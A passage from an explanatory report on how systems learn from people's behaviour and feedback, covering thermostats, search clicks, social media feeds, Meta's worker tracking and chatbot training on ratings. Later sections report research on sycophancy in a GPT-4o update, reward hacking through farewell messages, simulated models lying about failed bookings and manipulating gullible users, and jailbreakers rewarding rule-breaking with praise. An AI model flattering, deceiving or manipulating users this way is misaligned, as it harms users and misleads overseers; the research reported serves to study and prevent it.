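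One man was happy with his Nest thermostat in February, but by August he was thinking of uninstalling it. His pregnant daughter disliked the heat when she came to visit, so the family turned the temperature down for her. The thermostat then added the lower temperature to its schedule. "I can't train it to make different assumptions," he complained.

Averaging over more evenings wouldn't have solved his problem. Suppose a family keeps the house at 72°F on seven evenings and at 68°F on the three when the daughter is there. The average is 70.8°F, which is too warm for her and too cool for everyone else. The family wants a temperature that depends on who is in the house, but Auto-Schedule learned only from changes to the controls. Yang and Newman accept that a thermostat could also sense guests or the weather, but they argue that some of the problem would remain, because people's preferences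 change and some situations are too rare to form a pattern.

Nine participants said the thermostat remembered their settings well enough, and many of them kept regular hours or steady temperatures. Eight said the learning did not work well.

The Nest's ease of use may have made the learning harder. One woman had found her old thermostat so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors in summer rather than adjust it. With the Nest, she could change the temperature from her phone. Another participant used an iPad by the bed to turn up the heat if he woke up freezing. Both were more comfortable, but the thermostat now recorded adjustments for passing discomforts that people used to put up with. Yang and Newman found no clear evidence that the learning saved energy, and one participant thought the Nest kept his house warm for longer than he would have by setting the temperature by hand.

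Some people changed their behavior to suit the thermostat. One man had constantly changed the temperature in the first week because it was fun, and found that the resulting schedule was "all over the map". He erased it and started again, making no more than three changes a day. Another, whose thermostat had wrongly registered him as out while he was working at home, walked past its motion sensor once an hour for the next six hours.

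These people knew they were teaching a machine but not how it learned, so their teaching didn't always work. The man who had deliberately limited his changes later deleted some temporary settings from the schedule. The thermostat stopped learning from him, and he suspected it was his own fault.

Other people in the house often knew even less. The person who bought the Nest usually took an interest in its features, while the rest of the household often used it like any other thermostat, so it could learn from several people when only one of them knew it was learning. One participant set his schedule by hand because he didn't want the Nest to learn from his family, who in his view made the house needlessly hot or cold.

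Yang and Newman propose *exception flagging*, in which a system learns from ordinary behaviour unless the user marks an action to be ignored. The father could have flagged the change he made for his daughter. Yang and Newman point out that people may not know at the time that a change is an exception. Flagging also seems better suited to unusual visits than to bad habits, because someone acting out of habit doesn't think she is doing anything unusual.

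The study can't show how common these problems are today, because it covered the first version of the Nest and 18 of the 19 main users were men, mostly well off and keen on technology. But any system that records only the change in temperature has to guess the reason for it.

### Clicks depend on what people see first

A search engine records which results people click and can infer from the clicks which ones are useful. One problem is *position bias*, the tendency of links near the top of a page to attract clicks because people see them first.

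Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately interpreting clickthrough data as implicit feedback*, tracked people's eyes as they searched the web and compared the feedback from their clicks with relevance ratings that people had made by hand. They concluded that clicks are "informative but biased". A simple formula shows how the bias can arise:

P(click) = P(look) × P(click | look)

P(look) is the probability that a searcher looks at a link, and P(click | look) is the probability that a searcher who looks at it clicks it. Suppose 90% of searchers look at the first link on a page and 20% of those click it, while 30% look at the fifth link and 50% of those click it. The first link then gets a click from 18% of searchers and the fifth from 15%. A search engine that ranks links by clicks will keep the worse link at the top, where it will continue to get more clicks.

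A search engine arranges the results page and then uses people's reactions to that arrangement as evidence of what they want, so it is partly learning from its own earlier ranking. By contrast, a car company that films a junction doesn't decide where the stop sign goes.

Engineers can correct for much of this. If they show the same link in different positions to different people, they can estimate how often people look at each position and divide the click rates by that estimate. They can also treat clicks as comparisons, since someone who reads past two links and clicks the third probably prefers it to the first two. Joachims and colleagues found that such preferences were reasonably accurate on average, and Joachims (2007) reported that this was also true across a series of reworded searches.

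Such corrections help an engine estimate what a person would click if she saw everything, but not whether she would be glad she had clicked.

### When impulse keeps somebody watching

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a social media platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest has eaten nearly all of them. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

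Their model divides a user into an impulsive part, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective part, which judges whether the time was well spent. If a post appeals to the impulsive part, the user moves on to the next post without deciding to. Otherwise, the reflective part decides whether to stay, and it also decides whether to open the app.

The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of a post to her while she still wants more.
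- W is what she could have got from spending the same time elsewhere.
- q is the probability, after each post, that she still wants more.
- p is the probability that a post carries her on to the next one by impulse.

On average she sees 1/(1 − q) posts before she has had enough, and gains v − W from each. Impulse then keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) posts on average. These are worth nothing to her and cost her W each. If she opens the app, therefore:

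expected value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected length of a visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected value is negative, she stays away. For example, let W be 1, v be 1.5 and q be 0.9, and suppose the platform makes its posts steadily more *moreish*, which in the model means raising p:

| Probability that impulse carries her on (p) | Posts per visit | Value of the visit to her |
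|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 14.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0, she stays away | 0 |

If a platform measures only the length of visits, its results will steadily improve as it moves down the table, until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only p, the choice of p that makes visits longest leaves the user with no value.

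Visits of the same length can also differ in value to her. In the table, a visit of 14 posts is worth 1. If the posts were not moreish at all but held her interest for longer, with q at about 0.93, she would still see 14 posts on average, but the visit would be worth 7. The platform can't distinguish these cases by timing her, just as a car company can't tell from clips of rolling stops whether the driver is acting out of habit.

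Moreish posts can be good for her in this model. Suppose that raising p also makes posts more enjoyable, so that v is 1.5 + 0.4p. The value of a visit then rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and over that range longer visits do mean a happier user. Above 0.5 the value falls, and the longest visits, at nearly 19 posts, are again worth nothing to her.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that only wants its users to be happy. Even that platform fails its users, because it treats what they do as what they want. Changing a company's motives therefore wouldn't be enough to fix the problem, which many people blame on the pursuit of advertising money.

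The model assumes that the reflective part is right about what the user wants. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a normative assumption, and people could dispute it. Somebody might later disapprove of an evening spent on silly videos, even though she needed the rest. The model also assumes that people open an app only when they expect the visit to be worthwhile, which would make how often they return better evidence of value than how long they stay. But many people also open apps out of habit.

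### What Twitter's users wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether a platform that ranks posts by expected engagement gives people what they say they want. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users of Twitter, now called X. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for each user, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

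Twitter's own experiments had found that its algorithm made people spend more time on the site than the chronological feed did. But people rated the tweets the algorithm picked only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the chronological feed, a very small difference. (A standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary.) They rated the political tweets it picked 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological feed. If engagement measured value well, people should have clearly preferred the tweets the algorithm picked.

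The tweets the algorithm picked were also angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. The political tweets it picked were more hostile to the other side and made readers feel worse about that side.

For political tweets, this fits the worry about impulse, but it doesn't show that the feed as a whole made people worse off. It also doesn't fully test the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, because participants rated tweets one at a time, and a person could want to see each of a hundred tweets but still regret the hour she spent on them.

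Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by *stated preference*, or what people say they want, instead of by what they engage with. Of the twenty or so tweets each user rated, they took the ten with the highest ratings. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It was also less hostile mainly because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed.

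Asking people what they want can therefore remove some impulsive reactions, but people may also endorse things that make a feed worse. The researchers caution that they had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and Twitter's algorithm had picked half of them. Users might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if there had been more of them.

A newer study found less sign of this problem. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave Americans aged 18 to 24 one minute to scroll through eight posts and react naturally. Participants then divided ten coins among eight other posts, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. Of 38 eligible people, 34 engaged with low-quality news even though they gave that kind of post at most one coin. The time limit and the instruction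 to react instinctively may have made this gap larger than in ordinary use.

Twenty of these people then designed a news feed for an invented character. They put more trustworthy sources near the top than a feed ranked by popularity did, and kept a similar mix of political views. However, unlike the Twitter users, they were choosing for somebody else, and people may be more open-minded about what others should read.

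The way a system asks about preferences also matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred a feed based on an interview 48% of the time and a baseline feed 29%, and had no preference otherwise. Other participants, who set their preferences through a more structured manual process, preferred the resulting feed 33% of the time and the baseline 28%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

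### Surveys on working platforms

Platforms have begun to use people's survey answers as well as their behaviour. Meta asks a random sample of people watching Facebook's short videos how well a video matches their interests. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that when Meta's earlier rules predicted a match, they were right only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%.

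Few people answer any given survey, so the model learns to predict the answers from the likes, shares and other behaviour that Meta's main system already predicts. Most of the evidence is still behaviour, but the survey answers help the system interpret it. Meta reports that in a test on more than 10 million users, low survey ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. These results suggest that better information about users can raise satisfaction and engagement together, as in the part of the model where longer visits mean happier users.

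But a video can match someone's interests even if she doesn't endorse watching it. A person who wishes she spent less time on celebrity gossip could truthfully answer that a gossip video matches her interests very well.

*Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, compared three survey questions. The first asked viewers how well a video matched their interests, the second whether it was worth their time, and the third how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. The third question was the best predictor of whether people came back the next day, and the researchers built it into the ranking system of a large platform.

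Asking a viewer whether a video was worth her time seems closest to asking what she endorses. The researchers didn't choose that question because they judged the questions by how well they predicted behaviour. A person who can't stop checking an app may predict quite accurately that she will be back tomorrow, even if she doesn't endorse the habit.

### Recording office workers

In April 2026, Meta began installing software on its US employees' computers to record how they worked, in order to train *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. The programme, the Model Capability Initiative, recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and took occasional screenshots to show what the person was working on. It ran in a list of approved apps and websites, including Gmail and the programming tool VS Code, according to Entrepreneur's *'This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable'*.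 It covered both full-time staff and contingent workers, but did not record phones.

Artvoice's *Meta Is Recording Its Employees' Keystrokes And Mouse Clicks To Train AI* (2026) reports that Reuters saw the internal memos on 21 April. According to one memo, AI models struggled with tasks such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and employees could help "simply by doing their daily work". In the terms of the teaching experiments, Meta was asking its staff to do their tasks rather than show how to do them.

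The most popular comment under the announcement was a question about how to opt out. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied that there was "no option to opt out of this on your work provided laptop", Entrepreneur reported. Meta said it would use the data only to train AI and not to judge anyone's performance.

By early June, more than 1,500 workers had signed a petition against the programme. Meta then told staff that they could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, according to a BBC report cited in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026). Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought Meta was unlikely to grant every request for a permanent exemption.

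On 22 June, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026) reported that Meta was pausing the programme because sensitive data had been visible to the whole company. A day later, *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that nobody knew how long the pause would last. On 15 September, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Business Standard, 2026) described the programme as suspended. It is not publicly known whether Meta trained any model on the recordings it had already made.

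Meta's employees were at the third degree of awareness. The memo gave a few examples of skills the models lacked, but employees did not know which of the thousands of things they did each day would teach an agent something.

They also had reasons to behave differently. Bosworth had written that agents would "primarily do the work" while people directed and reviewed them, and The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents* reported that Meta planned to cut a tenth of its workforce from 20 May. An employee who expected an agent to take her job had little reason to teach it well. Telling people that they are teaching an AI system therefore has a disadvantage if they don't want it to succeed.

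The pauses could have changed the data too. If employees paused the recording whenever they cut corners, the remaining recordings would have shown better work than usual. If they paused it when handling confidential cases, the recordings would have left out some of their most careful work. Anyone training a model on the data would need to know which was more common.

Ordinary work is probably a good source of examples for using menus and shortcuts, because an employee who picks the right item from a dropdown menu is doing what she would want an agent to do. But Meta wanted agents that could take over whole tasks, which involve deciding what to check, whom to ask and when to stop. People develop habits in making these decisions that they might not recommend, such as closing a security warning without reading it.

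An AI system can also learn the wrong lesson from good work if the reason for it isn't on the screen. Suppose a clerk processes 200 invoices a month and opens the attachments for only the 20 from suppliers she doesn't know. Four invoices are fraudulent, all from unfamiliar suppliers, so she catches every one. The screen recording shows her opening one attachment in ten, but not which suppliers she knows.

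An agent that copies how often the clerk opens attachments, without learning how she chooses them, would open 20 at random and catch 0.4 fraudulent invoices a month on average. If it always took the most likely action, it would open none and approve all four fraudulent invoices. The clerk could prevent this by explaining why she opens some attachments and not others, but she has no reason to while doing her daily work.

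## Chatbot users and web authors as teachers

Unlike the clerk, who had no reason to say why she opened some attachments and not others, chatbot users often explain themselves, because a correction like "no, I meant the other account" gets them a better answer. A company that trains on their conversations can therefore learn from their comments on its system's work as well as from their behaviour. But users write those comments to finish their own tasks, and they rarely think about what the next version of the chatbot will learn from them.

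### How engineers turn a conversation into a lesson

Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a pasta recipe, then writes that it should be vegan. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) uses this as an example of feedback that suits one person but shouldn't change the answer for everybody. Engineers could treat his message as a complaint and label the recipe "bad", so that training makes similar answers less likely. They could also have a model rewrite the recipe and train the chatbot to prefer the new version. Either way, the chatbot may learn to leave out cheese for people who want it.

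Other reactions are just as ambiguous:

| What the user does | How engineers may read it | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Presses a thumbs-up or a heart | The answer was good | It agreed with her, or she was saying goodbye |
| Asks again in other words | The answer missed the point | She has changed her mind about what she wants |
| Corrects the answer | The answer was wrong | She is adding a wish she hadn't mentioned, or she is mistaken |
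| Thanks the chatbot | The answer was good | She is polite, or the chatbot has just broken a rule for her |
| Stops writing | She was satisfied, or she was not | Nothing about the answer: her train arrived |

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, counted how often people react in these ways by having an AI model sort users' messages from WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of the messages refined an earlier request or gave feedback on the answer, 5% repeated a request unchanged and 1% expressed satisfaction. The rest opened a conversation or moved on to something new. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were refinements or feedback. Satisfied people presumably leave without saying so, which means long conversations come mostly from people who are still unhappy.

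*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) explains that WildChat's users got free access to the chatbot in exchange for sharing their logs. They knew their conversations would be kept, but had less reason to suspect that rephrasing a question would count as negative feedback.

Feedback is difficult to recognise. Liu and colleagues read 109 conversations and labelled every message after the first for feedback, then had a small AI model, GPT-4o-mini, do the same. The model found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Newer models may do better, but a company with millions of conversations has to rely on a model to find feedback, and the model's errors go into the training data along with the ambiguities in users' messages.

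### When thanks reward a broken rule

A simple way to train on feedback is to encourage answers that people praised and discourage answers they complained about. To see what people were praising, Liu and colleagues compared requests that led to praise with randomly chosen requests. They did this in WildChat and a second collection, LMSYS, which comes from a website where people test chatbots against each other.

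In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the random ones. The researchers read these requests and found that users tended to praise the chatbot for answering an improper request instead of refusing. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to *jailbreak* the chatbot, or get it to break its safety rules, and praised it to encourage it to go further.

Some of these people may have known that praise could train a system, but their praise would mislead it even if none of them knew. They wanted a forbidden answer, got it and said thank you. A system that treats thanks as approval will become more likely to give that answer to everybody.

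Praise meant something different in WildChat, where people mostly wanted help with everyday tasks. The requests that led to praise were on average the best written, perhaps because people were thanking the chatbot for good answers to clear, difficult questions. A rule that works for one group of users can therefore fail for another.

### Training on complaints

Complaints contain more information than praise because people often say what was wrong. To test whether that information helps, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests whose first answers had drawn complaints. It wrote one set from the request alone and another from the request, the first answer and the complaint. The researchers then trained two small language models, Vicuna and Mistral, on each set.

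Using the complaints raised the score in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written for the test. It lowered the score in all four on WildBench, which has longer and more complicated requests from real users. For a Mistral model trained on WildChat conversations, the MT-Bench score rose from 5.8 to 6.3, but the WildBench score fell from 52 to 32.

Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are harder, or that they already state clearly what the user wants. People often complain because their first request left something out. A model trained on those complaints learns to guess at unstated wishes, which is unhelpful when the request is already complete.

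Jin and colleagues, who work at Meta and Johns Hopkins University, got better results from a similar idea. When a user asked for a change, they had a model rewrite its earlier answer accordingly and then trained it to prefer the rewrite, using a method called *direct preference optimisation*. For each pair of answers, training pushes up this score:

score = σ(β × [log(π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻))])

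Here y⁺ is the rewrite and y⁻ is the original answer. π is the probability that the model now gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly changes in these probabilities affect the score. Before training, both logarithms are zero, so the score is 0.5. If training doubles the probability of the rewrite and halves that of the original, the score rises to 0.8 when β is 1.

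The model also received a *persona*, a summary of the user's tastes that an AI model had written from the user's earlier conversations. This could let the system learn that the vegan wants vegan recipes without learning that everybody does.

Jin and colleagues then had an AI judge compare the model's answers with the ones ChatGPT had given. Before training, the judge preferred the model's answers 32.5% of the time. This rose to 52.0% after training on rewrites that took the users' feedback into account, and to 46.3% after training on rewrites made without it. The content of the feedback therefore accounts for about 6 of the nearly 20 points gained.

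The gain also depended heavily on a filter. A second AI model scored each rewrite, and the researchers discarded any that scored lower than the original answer, along with other low-quality examples. Without the filter, feedback improved the model by only 2.5 points. The filter keeps out harmful lessons, but it means that the scoring model determines which user requests the system learns from, much as Tesla's labellers decide which behaviour is worth learning from.

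Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply to Liu and colleagues, arguing that feedback is useful and that AI judges fail to notice the improvement. They planted errors in answers to 500 difficult questions. For example, they changed a command for deleting inactive users from a database so that it deleted every user. A small model then tried to improve the altered answers, and fixed 78% of the errors with simulated feedback and 43% without. In a test using complaints from real conversations, it fixed 53% with the complaints and 26% without. A larger model fixed more errors without feedback, but the real complaints still raised its rate from 70% to 89%.

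The researchers then took the cases in which only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem, and showed both answers to an AI judge without the complaint. For the larger model's answers to real users, the judge chose the corrected one just 34% of the time. Liu and colleagues had also relied on AI scorers, so their poor results may partly reflect what those scorers missed.

This reply is stronger for the planted errors than for the real complaints, because an AI model also judged whether each problem had been fixed. Its judgments agreed well with a human check on the planted errors (0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly on the real complaints (0.24). Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether feedback improves a single answer, while Liu and colleagues tested whether it improves a model trained on many such answers. A complaint can improve an answer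 without improving the model, as the vegan's does.

Before these tests, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had an AI model decide which real feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The model decided that 48% of it should, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of the model's decisions. If that is typical, a company that trains one chatbot for everybody on unfiltered feedback will be teaching it individual users' tastes about half the time.

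### A heart that meant goodbye

Few people write feedback when they are pleased, but some press a button. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its chatbot on "love" reactions, the hearts users can add to a message by holding a finger on it.

The researchers first trained a *reward model*, an AI model whose output is used as a score to train another model. It learned from a million messages to predict how likely a message was to receive a heart. Users put hearts on only about 0.1% of messages, so the researchers included extra examples with hearts to raise the share to 10%. They labelled every message without a heart 0, so a user who had never noticed the button gave a negative label to each answer she read without realizing it.

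Han and colleagues then trained three versions of the chatbot, all using the same helpfulness and safety scores, weighted 0.7 and 0.3. The heart score had a weight of 0 in the first version, 0.1 in the second and 0.3 in the third. In a live test with at least a million requests for each version, the second received 9.7% more hearts than the first, and the third received 28% more than the first, a rise from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128.

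The chatbot had become more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. It also said goodbye more often, with the word "bye" appearing in 0.7% of messages from the first version, 2.0% from the second and 2.8% from the third. When one user kept typing gibberish, the third version answered every message with another "bye".

Users often put a heart on the last message of a conversation they had enjoyed, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model learned that farewells earn hearts. This is causal confusion, as in the driving network that brakes only because it was already braking. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

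Other problems were less visible. The helpfulness score fell by 4% in the second version and 16% in the third. Safety also declined, because people rarely put a heart on a refusal, even when refusing was right. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Han and colleagues recommend giving hearts a small weight alongside other scores, and consider the second version a reasonable balance.

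They chose hearts because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. Meta's researchers judged survey questions about videos in much the same way. Both methods have the same weakness, which is that people also come back out of habit.

### The flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a new version of ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that it had trained partly on users' ratings. The new version was *sycophantic*, a word Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses for models that pursue human approval single-mindedly, often with flattery or easy agreement. According to OpenAI, the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

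OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI published two accounts. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with the chatbot change over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company trains its updates and what it had changed. The software blogger Willison (2025) called the first account "relatively thin" and preferred the second.

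OpenAI starts with a model that has learned to predict text and trains it further on good example answers. It then uses reinforcement learning with several scores, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it more recent data.

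Each change had looked like an improvement by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of its main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought that users' ratings had probably increased the shift towards sycophancy, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a frank answer has a main score of 8 and a flattering one has a main score of 7, while users rate the frank answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If user ratings are added with a weight of 0.1, the frank answer scores higher, 8.5 to 7.9. If the weight is raised to 0.3 and the main scores and user ratings stay the same, the flattering answer scores higher, 9.7 to 9.5.

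Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, but none of those the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI had also given the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This second test was very unlikely to reveal the sycophancy, because it measured users' approval, which training had made the model better at getting.

Some of OpenAI's internal expert testers did report that the model felt slightly off. They knew the company's written principles for how its models should behave, and they knew their opinions would be used to judge the model. OpenAI released the update anyway because the results from users were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

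OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its approval process, to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good, and to give more weight to its expert testers. It also planned a trial phase for users who volunteer to give direct feedback, and said it would change how it uses ratings so that long-term satisfaction counts for more. It kept ratings, which it still considers useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

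The case is good evidence that ratings can contribute to sycophancy in a real product, but it can't show how much they contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a comparison with a model trained without the ratings. The best evidence from such comparisons comes from simulations.

### Learning whom to manipulate

Six months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when a model is trained only to win users' approval (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its maker had already trained to be safe. Other AI models played the users, talking to it and rating its answers. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, had it talk to more simulated users, and repeated this for several rounds.

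They tried four kinds of conversation in which a user might approve of something harmful:

| Conversation | What tended to earn a good rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about personal problems | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | No mention that the booking tool had failed | Claim the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
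| Deciding whether to try something risky | The user going ahead and enjoying it | Leave out the risks |
| Discussing politics | Agreement | Agree even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. The same happened with models from another family, Gemma 2, including one about three times as large.

Most people would not respond well to a chatbot that encouraged them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of users who would. In conversations about personal problems, they made 2% of users easily influenced and the rest independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and kept giving everyone else sensible advice.

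Suppose the influenced users, who make up 2% of the total, approve only of encouragement, and the other 98% approve only of good advice. A model that gives everybody good advice has an approval rate of 98%, while one that encourages everybody has a rate of 2%. A model that can tell the two groups apart can reach 100%, and training keeps pushing it towards those last two percentage points. The model had a description of each user, which hinted that people in the first group were gullible. The researchers got similar results when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, so any recognisable difference between the groups may be enough.

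A user in the 2% gives a thumbs-up to thank the chatbot for its support, without knowing that she is also teaching it how to treat people who resemble her. The majority of users can't correct what the chatbot learns with their own ratings, because it treats them well.

The usual safeguards worked only partly. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total, but the harmful behaviour hardly declined. They also had another AI model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the model stopped lying about the booking and instead steered people away from making one, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Published tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to reveal the problem. When only 2% of users were easily influenced, the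 trained model scored about the same on these tests as the original.

The biggest weakness of the study is that no real people took part. The researchers chose situations where they expected trouble and wrote the instructions that made simulated users approve of harm, and they call their setup for risky decisions unrealistic. Except in the tests with safety data, the model was also trained only on approval, whereas Meta and OpenAI combine it with other scores. Han and colleagues' live test gives some idea of what happens when approval from real people is a small part of training. They report cheerfulness and needless goodbyes, but no manipulation of this kind. Still, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where one might expect to find the most easily influenced users.

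### When the system changes its teachers

A search engine learns from clicks that its ranking has influenced. A chatbot can influence its feedback more, because it can change users before they rate it.

In Williams and colleagues' conversations about risky decisions, the user starts out unsure. The chatbot plays down the risks, and the user goes ahead, enjoys it, and gives the chatbot better ratings for the rest of the conversation. The ratings are sincere, but the chatbot helped bring about the user's satisfaction, and training on them makes the next version more persuasive.

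The same thing can happen to a whole population over several updates, partly because of which users stay. Suppose 100 users rate answers, and 60 prefer frank ones while 40 prefer flattering ones. The company releases a flattering version, and half of those who prefer frankness stop using it. The next ratings come from 30 people who prefer frankness and 40 who prefer flattery, so 57% now favor flattery, although nobody has changed their mind. If 6 of the 30 then come to expect praise, the majority grows to 66%. The company would find in its data that people want flattery, which would be true of its remaining users.

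None of these studies measured such a loop in real users over several updates. Williams and colleagues retrained their model many times, but the same AI models played the users in every round, so the experiment shows a system adapting to simulated users but doesn't show a population changing in response. The numbers above only illustrate how the loop would work.

A feedback loop between users and models can also be useful. Jin and colleagues expect people to give more written feedback once they know that models learn from it. Users who see their corrections lead to better answers have a reason to correct more carefully, but a user who rates an answer today usually can't tell whether next month's version has learned anything from her.

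### People who write about AI

Most of the text used to train a language model comes from people who never talked to it. They wrote articles, stories and forum posts for human readers, and companies later collected these from the web. Some of this text is about AI, and much of that describes AI systems that deceive or attack people. Novelists who invent murderous computers don't endorse what the computers do, and safety researchers describe lying chatbots to help prevent them. But a model that learns to predict these writers' words might still learn that AI systems behave this way.

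In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion adjustable numbers and learned from about 550 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words), but the training text about AI differed. The first model learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed most text about AI, along with text about evil machines in fiction, which came to about 9% of the main collection. The third and fourth learned from ordinary text plus documents that other AI models had written for the experiment, which made up about 1% of the total. The third model's documents showed AI systems misbehaving, while the fourth's showed them behaving well despite the same temptations.

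The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of situations, each with two possible actions. In one, the model had to design its successor and could make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to the model's own. The added documents covered situations like those in one set of questions, which was based on articles. The other set, based on textbooks, had no matching documents, so it tested whether what the models learned from the documents carried over to other situations. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action.

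| What the model read about AI | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that stories about bad AI make models worse is fairly weak. Adding them to the training data raised the rate of harmful choices by 6 points on the questions they covered and made no difference on the others. Removing text about AI had a larger effect, but the filter also removed neutral and favourable text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bad examples. The model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action close to 50% of the time, about what random choice would produce, so it may not have had much of a tendency in either direction.

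The effect of good examples is much larger, and it appeared on the textbook questions too. It also lasted through a version of the further training that companies use to make a model helpful and safe before release, which Tice and colleagues gave all four models. Afterwards, with an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained only on ordinary text. The model trained on extra bad examples also behaved better than the ordinary one, perhaps because later training can more easily correct behaviour that a model has already learned to represent. But the harm persisted when the researchers added bad examples only late in training.

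Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task, and these models are far smaller than the ones companies now release. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per condition, so some smaller differences may be due to chance. The good examples also lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points.

The results are mostly reassuring for web authors. The fourth model was trained on all the ordinary web text about dangerous AI and still did far better than the model trained without it. The fourth model was also trained on extra documents, written specifically to teach a model, that explained why the AI in each story had turned down the harmful option. These documents made up about 1% of its training text.

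## Changing the learning method

Tice and colleagues changed what a model learned by adding documents to its training text. Engineers can also keep the same recordings and change how a system learns from them. They might give some drivers more weight than others, add people's opinions of the clips, or write a rule that overrides the network. Most of these methods correct clumsy driving better than they correct drivers' habits.

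### Giving skilled people more weight

Behavioural cloning counts every clip equally, whoever made it. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method whose only extra requirement is a label for who made each recording. Its example is a system that learns chess from a large collection of games. The system isn't told which players are grandmasters and which are novices, but it can estimate this if each game is labelled with who played it.

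The method assumes that there is one best policy, π*, and that each person follows it some of the time and otherwise acts at random:

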